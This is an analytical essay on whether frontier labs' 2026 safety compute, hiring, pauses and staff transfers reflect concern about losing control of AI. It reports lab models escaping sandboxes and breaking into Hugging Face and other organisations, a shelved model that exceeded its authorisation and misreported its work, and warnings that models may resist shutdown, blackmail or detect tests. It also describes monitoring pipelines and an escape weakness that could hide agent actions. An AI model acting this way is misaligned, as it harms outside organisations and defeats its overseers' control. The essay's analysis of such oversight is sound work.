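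Strauss and colleagues blame this on commercial incentives, because a company has little reason to publish evidence that its own product misleads or harms customers. The pattern also seems to support critics who think that talk of extinction draws resources away from present harms. But Strauss and colleagues' "alignment" category includes all the training that turns a raw model into a usable chatbot, so its growth could come from fear of superintelligence, competition for users, or both.

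The sample has gaps that affect the comparison. The main database held no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues took those from the company's website. They counted every research post by Anthropic and OpenAI as generative AI research, but relied on keywords such as "language model" for the other companies. They did not search Meta's website by hand.

### An unexpected ranking

People who follow AI safety generally assume that Anthropic devotes the largest share of its resources to safety, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind some way behind. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) checked whether the three labs' publications matched that reputation. The sample had 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index since 2023.

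Finke gave only the titles to a Gemini model, which estimated how likely each one was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a paper as safety research if the model gave that topic a probability of more than half, and fitted a curve to each lab's share over time. Safety's share had risen at OpenAI and risen slightly, from a lower level, at Google DeepMind. It had fallen steadily at Anthropic, and Finke concluded that the company owed its reputation mostly to its work around 2023. Judged only on recent output, Anthropic and OpenAI might rank equally.

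The fall at Anthropic is the least certain of these results. Anthropic posts much of its alignment research on a separate website that the count did not cover, and many of those posts date from 2025, so the share may have fallen partly because the safety work appeared elsewhere. Finke also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more. The samples are so small that the labs' 90% confidence ranges overlap or nearly overlap.

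Google DeepMind's low share is also hard to interpret, because the company publishes many scientific papers unrelated to its Gemini models, and each one lowers the percentage. Finke nonetheless thinks the index may be a better guide to how researchers spend their time than a company blog, because a blog shows what the company wants visitors to read.

### What a count of papers misses

Secrecy affects some safety topics more than others. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending models against hostile inputs can teach attackers how to get round the defence, whereas interpretability findings are fairly harmless to publish. Interpretability may therefore make up a smaller share of the research than its 24% share of the papers. Labs also have a reason to keep research private when it makes a model both safer and more capable, because it is valuable to competitors.

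According to Strauss and colleagues, labs have kept more of their findings internal in recent years as research teams have moved closer to product teams. If a lab withholds mostly capability research, safety's share of its published papers rises. For example, a lab might publish 10 safety papers and 90 others one year. If it does the same work the next year but publishes only half of the other papers, safety's share rises from 10% to 18%.

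The labs also have different standards for what deserves a post. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years and Google DeepMind's 233 papers cover three, so one OpenAI post may represent far more work than one DeepMind paper. Strauss and colleagues also left out some large pieces of safety work, such as system cards, which describe how a lab tested a new model and can run to hundreds of pages.

All three studies measure what a lab chooses to publish better than they measure how it divides its effort. It would still be worth noticing if a lab that had published many safety papers suddenly stopped, but a change of a few percentage points probably reflects publishing habits more than how the lab divides its effort.

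### Job adverts and staff time

Job adverts at least show what kinds of staff a company is trying to hire. Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the open roles at leading labs in early March 2026.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
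| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI had 21 open roles for designing its own chips, or 3% of its listings. That implies about 700 listings in all and around 50 in research. Much of the growth in sales came from engineers who help other businesses use AI.

These figures do not give safety's share of hiring. Denain and Hutcheson count safety and capability research together, and some safety jobs, such as looking for customers who misuse a model, may fall outside research. Adverts also show the jobs a company wants to fill, not its existing staff, and one advert may lead to ten hires or none. Any company whose revenue is growing this fast would be expected to add sales staff rapidly, even if it prioritised safety in its research budget. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of both companies' adverts, so researchers could at least track advertised safety roles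 over time.

Estimates of existing safety staff are rougher still. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Olson called the investment in safety roles a "rounding error" next to the money for making systems more powerful. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz) reports that Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September. But most of them are not researchers, so the number of capability researchers would be a fairer comparison.

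OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports that the weeks of work its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. No other major research area grew by as many weeks. The increase came from new hires and researchers who moved from other work, and growth picked up significantly after the break-in at Hugging Face.

This is better evidence of a change in priorities than a paper count, because OpenAI could have used those weeks for something else. But it is a growth rate without a starting point. If total research time grew by a quarter, a 77% rise would take safety's share from 5% in January to about 7%, or from 20% to about 28%. OpenAI also counts only human weeks, which leaves out the agents that do a growing part of the research.

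### How much compute the labs have

The amount of safety work a percentage represents depends on the lab's total compute. Epoch AI estimates this total in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the lab's mix of chips in theoretical operations per second.

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its power capacity. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, divides the power by the watts each type of server needs, and converts the result to H100 equivalents. This gives 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The other figures, mostly from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute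 (yet)* (2026), are less certain.

| Lab | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps just under 2 million | A guess at its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | More than 1 million | A leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic, and known data centres |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Known data centres |
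| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably fewer than OpenAI | A guess at its share of Meta's chips |

The figure for Anthropic relies heavily on a rival's memo to investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. People could also disagree about whether a lab's compute should include the chips that Microsoft or Amazon use to run its models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks the choice could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%.

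None of these estimates separates safety from other uses, but they show why a percentage alone can mislead. A lab with xAI's compute that devoted 10% of it to safety would use 65,000 H100 equivalents, fewer than a lab with OpenAI's compute would use at 5%.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for pacing, reports that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. For research that AI did largely by itself, safety's share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as the work that counted as safety. OpenAI had withheld this kind of figure from the senators in 2024.

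Anthropic's 12% figure bears on OpenAI's 2023 strategy, which depended on AI systems doing alignment research. It suggests that a lab's agents can already devote twice as large a share of their work to safety as the lab's research does overall. Still, about 88% of the compute for AI-led research went to other work.

Anthropic called its estimates conservative. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, Soni reports. It also warned that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A team may spend a month working out how to test for deception and use almost no compute.

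One week is a small sample, and a big training run starting or finishing that week could change the percentage considerably. But the week ended before Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* and two months before Amodei called for a slowdown, so the figure is a useful record of how the company was using its chips before it promised to do more. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly and let its embedded evaluators check them, which would make later figures much more informative than this one.

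Even 6% of Anthropic's research compute may be a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, 6% would come to about $300 million in three months, compared with the $433 million Anthropic spent on all compute in 2023. Its safety research could therefore have grown enormously even though about 94% of its research compute went elsewhere.

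Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research compute, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1% to 2% that the *New Yorker* reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was a share of all OpenAI's compute, including what it used to serve customers. If research took half of Anthropic's compute, the 6% would be 3% of the total. Anthropic's figure also covers all of its safety teams, rather than a single team.

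### Where to draw the line

News reports soon gave the number other meanings. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the 6% to 12% as going to "safety monitoring". Anthropic does monitor its agents. In August it checked more than a billion of their decisions, blocked about one in 47,000, and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today. But this monitoring is a daily operation rather than research into better safeguards, and Anthropic reports it separately from its compute figures.

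Safety hiring can also be confusing because some of it is aimed at misuse. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found that in July 2026 labs were strengthening their safety teams to guard against biological and chemical attacks. OpenAI was offering a researcher in that field a base salary of up to $445,000. That researcher might prevent many deaths, but would be trying to stop people from misusing a model that is otherwise under control.

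Amodei counts this work when he defends Anthropic's priorities. In October 2026 he answered a critic by listing safety measures that had cost the company business (Mowshowitz reproduces the list). One was a set of filters against biological weapons that also block many legitimate questions. He wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and that competitors use this to sell their own models. As a costly signal, the filters are good evidence that Anthropic takes biological misuse seriously. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because a company could care a great deal about one danger and little about the other.

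Safety's share depends heavily on these choices, as a hypothetical lab illustrates. Suppose the lab uses 1,000 units of compute on research in a week. It uses 60 of them on alignment, interpretability and evaluation, including 20 on controlling future systems more capable than people. It uses another 50 on monitoring its own agents and 100 on training methods that make models both better behaved and more useful. Outside the research budget, it uses 40 units on filters that stop customers from misusing its products. Counting the filters adds 40 units to both safety and the total.

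| What counts as safety | Safety compute | Total compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future systems | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All alignment, interpretability and evaluation | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| The same, plus monitoring | 110 | 1,000 | 11% |
| The same, plus filters against misuse | 150 | 1,040 | 14% |
| The same, plus training that also improves the product | 250 | 1,040 | 24% |

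The lab could truthfully announce any of these figures, even though only 2% of its research compute went to the problem its chief executive gives speeches about.

Monitoring should arguably count when measuring how seriously a lab takes loss of control today, because it uses scarce chips and can catch an agent that is already misbehaving. It should not count as research on superintelligence, because Pachocki's main worry is that current monitoring methods will stop working on more capable models. Misuse filters should be counted separately. Safety training that also makes the product more appealing to customers is the hardest to classify. Anthropic counts work evenly balanced between safety and capability as capability, a rule that has the merit of making the company look less focused on safety.

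### Loss of control in a prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if it contains false statements or leaves out important facts. The website The State of AI points out that Anthropic's earlier warnings about extinction carried little risk for the company and set it apart from competitors, whereas its managers were legally liable for the warnings in the prospectus. That liability makes the prospectus warnings more credible than the earlier ones, though it doesn't prove them.

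Reporters saw a draft of Anthropic's filing for investors in September 2026, and the company filed publicly in October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. The equivalent section in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, took up 38 of more than 250 pages.

Anthropic told investors that its models might resist being shut down, hide or manipulate information, or try something resembling blackmail. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company's admission that models may notice when they are being tested, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also wrote that models that help to build their successors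 could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might arrive too quickly for the company to test and safeguard them.

The filing presents these as dangers to shareholders, even though they could threaten everyone alive, because a prospectus exists to tell buyers how they could lose money. A serious incident with any lab's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business", even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.

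Legal liability adds only limited credibility to the warnings, because a company is far more likely to be sued over a risk it left out than over one it included, so its lawyers have every reason to list whatever might happen. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they go public. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic's managers did not consider loss of control too far-fetched to mention to investors, but not how likely they thought it was or how much they were doing about it.

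Anthropic's draft IPO filing gives investors no figure for what the company spends on safety. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025 went to computing and cloud capacity for training and running models. The accounts don't show how much of this paid for safety research.

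Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That was enough to hire every alignment researcher it wanted, so money was probably not the main limit on its safety research. The harder choice was how to divide its chips and the attention of its best people.

Anthropic's account of its plans to investors is more revealing than the list of risks, because it had to describe a business that they would want to buy. Mowshowitz reads the central plan as recursive self-improvement, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators but treated the rest of pacing as something the whole industry would have to do together. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Lawyers' caution could explain some of that, since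 a promise to give up revenue would worry buyers and could lead to a lawsuit if Anthropic broke it. About a month later, the company announced that it would unilaterally delay its next pretraining run.

The contracts in the filing limit how far any slowdown could go. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. The total is about seven times its revenue in the year to September 2026. Anthropic could run alignment experiments on those chips but would still need enough paying customers to cover the bill.

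## Pauses, delays and staff moves in 2026

Anthropic postponed a training run in 2026. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice and held back a finished model. Such decisions give rivals time to catch up, so they could be better evidence of a lab's priorities than essays or counts of papers. The strength of that evidence depends on what prompted each decision and what the company did with the time.

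### The break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had noticed an intruder a week earlier. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta said one of its Muse models had got into another company during a test by an outside security firm, and blamed a configuration mistake. Google announced on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

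OpenAI had further trouble in September. Its models had read public information on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That total mixes trivial cases, such as reading a public web page without permission, with serious ones, such as breaking into a company.

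In the break-ins, the test environment failed to contain the model, which is a security problem, and the model then attacked something outside the test, which is an alignment problem. A lab can fix the containment without changing how the model behaves if it gets out.

### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

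Early in August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in hacking tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" rating under its Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

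On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones and looked for more evidence that the models were aligned. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved its paused experiments into more secure environments, which supports that report.

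The pause covered only part of OpenAI's research. The company did not say it had stopped pretraining, and its staff kept using AI agents heavily. Constantin reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices.

### What the 20% refers to

OpenAI expanded its monitoring at the same time. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who should stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

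OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. Inference means running a model, whether for reinforcement learning, testing or customers. Xataka points out that the figure is not 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. The August rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every run of Astra with tools.

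OpenAI has not published how much inference it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert its 20% monitoring overhead into a share of all its compute. Suppose a lab uses 400 units of compute to serve customers, 300 for pretraining and 300 for other research. At a 20% overhead, monitoring 150 units of the other research would add 30 units, or about 3% of the new total. Monitoring all customer use as well would bring the addition to 110 units, or about 10%. The overhead is separate from the 2023 pledge.

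The monitoring may still be a more lasting sacrifice than the pause, because OpenAI pays for it as long as the models run. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had acknowledged in July that its own safeguards might reduce productivity, but Xataka notes that it gave no figure.

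### Astra's release and the second pause

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the restrictions on it. Fortune reported in September 2026 that it was the first model the company had rated Critical for cyber risk. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

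At the launch, OpenAI admitted that it was getting worse at monitoring its systems, and Pachocki's warning followed three days later. Someone can think the present model is safe enough to sell and still worry about the next one, but OpenAI released its most dangerous model to date knowing that its main safeguard was weakening. It had spent less than a month preparing for that model's new rating.

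Customers used Astra so much that OpenAI ran short of compute. By 11 September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Around the same time, Altman told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

Nine days later, OpenAI paused without them, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the decision to the probing of government websites. OpenAI later said more specifically that a configuration error had given a research model limited internet access.

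Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that no remaining route let agents "trivially" reach the internet while hiding from the monitors, which does not rule out difficult routes. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

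### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily is more likely to do things nobody allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted more than earlier models, so OpenAI held back an improvement that customers would have noticed.

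*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that news of the delay came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to address software developers. OpenAI may not have chosen this convenient moment to look responsible, since *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story.

This decision relates more closely to loss of control than most others that year. The warnings describe a system that exceeds its instructions and gives a misleading account of what it did, and these faults were small versions of that. They were also ordinary product faults, which a company that sells agents to businesses has good commercial reasons not to ship.

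OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, within eight weeks, by 19 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, it matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on one general capability index and came close on another. OpenAI had therefore lost some weeks of sales but had not fallen far behind.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has also delayed its next flagship model. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman described a step like Anthropic's postponed pretraining. But in their 30 November post, they mention only the September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost". No dated delay to a later model has become public.

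### Mythos and the postponed run

Anthropic's longest delay, of Claude Mythos Preview, began before the summer's incidents. In April the company gave the model, which had unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the company's warnings, says Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic was guarding against misuse by hackers, so the decision, like its filters against biological weapons, is weaker evidence about loss of control.

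In August, when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. By November it had postponed pretraining of its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

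Anthropic also reassigned staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were following them. This second group is about 2% of the company's roughly 5,300 people, but a larger share of its technical staff. Transfers are stronger evidence of a change in priorities than new hires because they take experienced people away from making models more capable. OpenAI has not published a comparable number, although transfers contributed to the 77% rise in the weeks its researchers spent on safety.

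Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models. The delay is meant to give people time to study each generation of models before it speeds up work on the next.

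Anthropic's version is much weaker than the proposed law. Older models can continue capability research during those two weeks, and the company itself decides which work counts as safety. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic has not said that anyone will check that it observes the 14-day wait or publish a log of what the new model did. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

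### How much progress six weeks represents

METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If the doubling continues at that rate, time horizons will grow by about 30% in six weeks, for example from 10 hours to 13.

| Period | Length | Growth in task length on trend |
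|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 7% |
| OpenAI's August pause of some reinforcement learning | 14 days | 9% |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days | 9% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | 30% |
| The wait Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days | 46% to 77% |
| Anthropic's holding back of Mythos | About 4 months | Slightly more than double |

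These figures measure how far the frontier would normally move in each period, not how much progress a lab gave up. Amodei wrote in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would offset some, but by no means all, of the delay (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Holding back Mythos delayed its general release, but Anthropic could still study it. A waiting period removes only one model from part of the research.

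Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

The six-week delay slowed Anthropic, but probably not to its 2025 pace. METR, which examined the company from inside between August and October, estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as in 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. At double speed, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks in every thirteen and still make slightly more progress than in a normal quarter of 2025.

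### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced any comparable pause, delay or staff transfer, although Hassabis and Musk had supported Amodei's September proposal.

Google continued to release models, bringing out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wanted to slow. Meta's approach already differed from OpenAI's in August, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

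A lab's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't postponed a run, because it can do so without telling anyone. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen its original November date. But a lab that had given up a lead for safety would have had good reason to publicise it in the autumn of 2026, when customers, recruits and politicians were asking what the labs were doing. Hassabis and Musk may therefore have been waiting for a coordinated slowdown, or may have agreed with Amodei without planning to change much.

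### Security work and alignment research

The companies spent much of the time on security. OpenAI isolated its experiments, restricted their network access and patched software. Anthropic built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and began to replace outside software with its own.

| Decision | Main work or problem | Kind |
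|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos | Keeping hacking skills from attackers | Misuse |
| OpenAI's August pause | Isolated environments and wider monitoring | Security and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run on hold | Evidence about the models' behaviour | Mostly alignment |
| OpenAI's September pause | Blocking routes to the internet | Security |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A model that exceeded its authorisation | Alignment |
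| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Protecting weights and improving alignment | Both, in unknown proportions |
| Anthropic's staff transfers | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | All four, with no breakdown |

Security helps prevent loss of control. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot copy itself there, and a thief who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards. But a company with no fear of superintelligence also has reason to protect its weights, because they are among the most expensive things it owns. Mathur reports that Anthropic wants to protect its algorithmic secrets in the same way, which would be sensible for any business with competitors.

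Alignment research has less of this commercial value, and the announcements contain little detail about it. OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques to more stages of training, rewarding models for honesty about what they had done, and discouraging them from exploiting faulty rewards. Anthropic said it was improving its training data and tasks, and checking whether models would remain easy to monitor under major new training methods before it adopted them. That check directly addresses Pachocki's worry, and could cost Anthropic a lot of money if it leads the company to reject a profitable method. But if most of the transferred employees went into security, the number of people working on alignment may have barely changed.

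### The order of events

The dates help to separate three explanations for these acts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back Mythos | Restraint |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Incident |
| 28 July | Lab employees ask for tools to pace AI | Statement |
| 30 July and 5 August | Anthropic and Meta disclose break-ins | Incident |
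| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Restraint |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | Restraint |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Release |
| 6 September | Pachocki warns about scaling at full speed | Statement |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing and Altman agrees | Statement |
| 18 September | Google discloses break-ins from May | Incident |
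| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training after a model gets online | Incident and restraint |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | Release |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Restraint |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | End of restraint |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models | Release |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus mentions the pretraining delay | Restraint |
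| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Release |
| By 19 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Release |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay, transfers and 14-day wait; OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Restraint and statement |

### Did the warnings cause the acts?

OpenAI's August pause came before the September essays, so they cannot have caused it. In their letter, which came before the pause, employees asked the government for tools but did not ask any lab to slow down. A more likely cause is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. It had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold, according to Fortune's August report (2026). That commitment seems to have affected the company's behaviour more than any speech about extinction did.

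The order of events at Anthropic fits better with the idea that the essay caused the delay. In August the company saw no need to slow down. Amodei called for pacing in his essay on 12 September, and by 26 October the company had told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Amodei would have found it awkward to go ahead at full speed after asking everyone else to slow down. But the dates fit equally well if he changed his mind over the summer, then wrote the essay and approved the delay. In that case the essay did not cause the delay, but it was good evidence of what Anthropic would do next.

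### Did the incidents cause both?

This explanation fits OpenAI well. Its first restrictions came immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and the September pause followed a model's unauthorised internet access. Pachocki and Amodei both cited Hugging Face in their warnings. In August, though, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It gave Astra's test results as a separate reason and said Astra was not involved in the break-in.

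Incidents alone do not explain which companies slowed down. Four labs disclosed break-ins by their models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had slowed anything down. Incidents were not necessary either, since Anthropic held back Mythos before any of these disclosures and denied that an incident had prompted its pretraining delay.

OpenAI's pauses are moderate evidence that its leaders were more willing than some rivals to give up training time for safety, because Google and Meta kept training after their own incidents. If every lab with an incident had stopped, the pauses would have been an automatic response to embarrassment. The comparison is rough, because it covers only four companies, OpenAI's incident drew the most attention, and OpenAI also had a written rule about Astra.

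### Were the acts commercially cheap?

Tech Trenches argues that they were. Anthropic's products arrived on schedule. The only delays were to a training run that outsiders couldn't see and to the general release of some newer models, which is on hold until the company gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the rise. It also accepts that something was delayed, because the delay is recorded in the prospectus.

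Tech Trenches notes that each of the year's warnings came close to a product launch or a share sale. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any date that autumn was close to one or the other. Anthropic alone released models on 22 September, in early October (the smaller Haiku 5.5, which Zvi Mowshowitz covers in *AI #189*) and on 9 November, and it sold shares on 19 November.

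A stronger argument is that restraint also benefits the lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which rivals then copied. He sees this as a way to improve the whole industry, but responsible acts also help the company hire. For OpenAI, stopping some training could have freed chips when it was turning away subscribers. Nobody has shown that it moved those chips to customers, and the shortage became public only after the August pause, so freeing chips can explain at most part of the September pause.

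Leading labs can also slow down more easily. Alberto wrote in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Slowing down for six weeks is less risky for them than for Meta or xAI. The difference between the labs that slowed and those that did not may therefore reflect their positions in the race as well as their leaders' fears.

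The 14-day wait is a small sacrifice for Anthropic. OpenAI lost 11 days of its most valuable research to the September pause, though it has not put a monetary value on them. Holding back Mythos for about four months and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra were more expensive, because each company could have been selling its model while rivals were releasing theirs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's record is mixed, because it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

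The effect of the pretraining delay on Anthropic is the hardest to estimate because the delay is not over. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January as planned, it will have lost about six weeks on one stage of one model while its other research continued. If its alignment work is not ready by then and it waits longer while Google and OpenAI train their next models, the delay will be much harder to explain as publicity.

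## Written safety rules, outside ratings and lobbying

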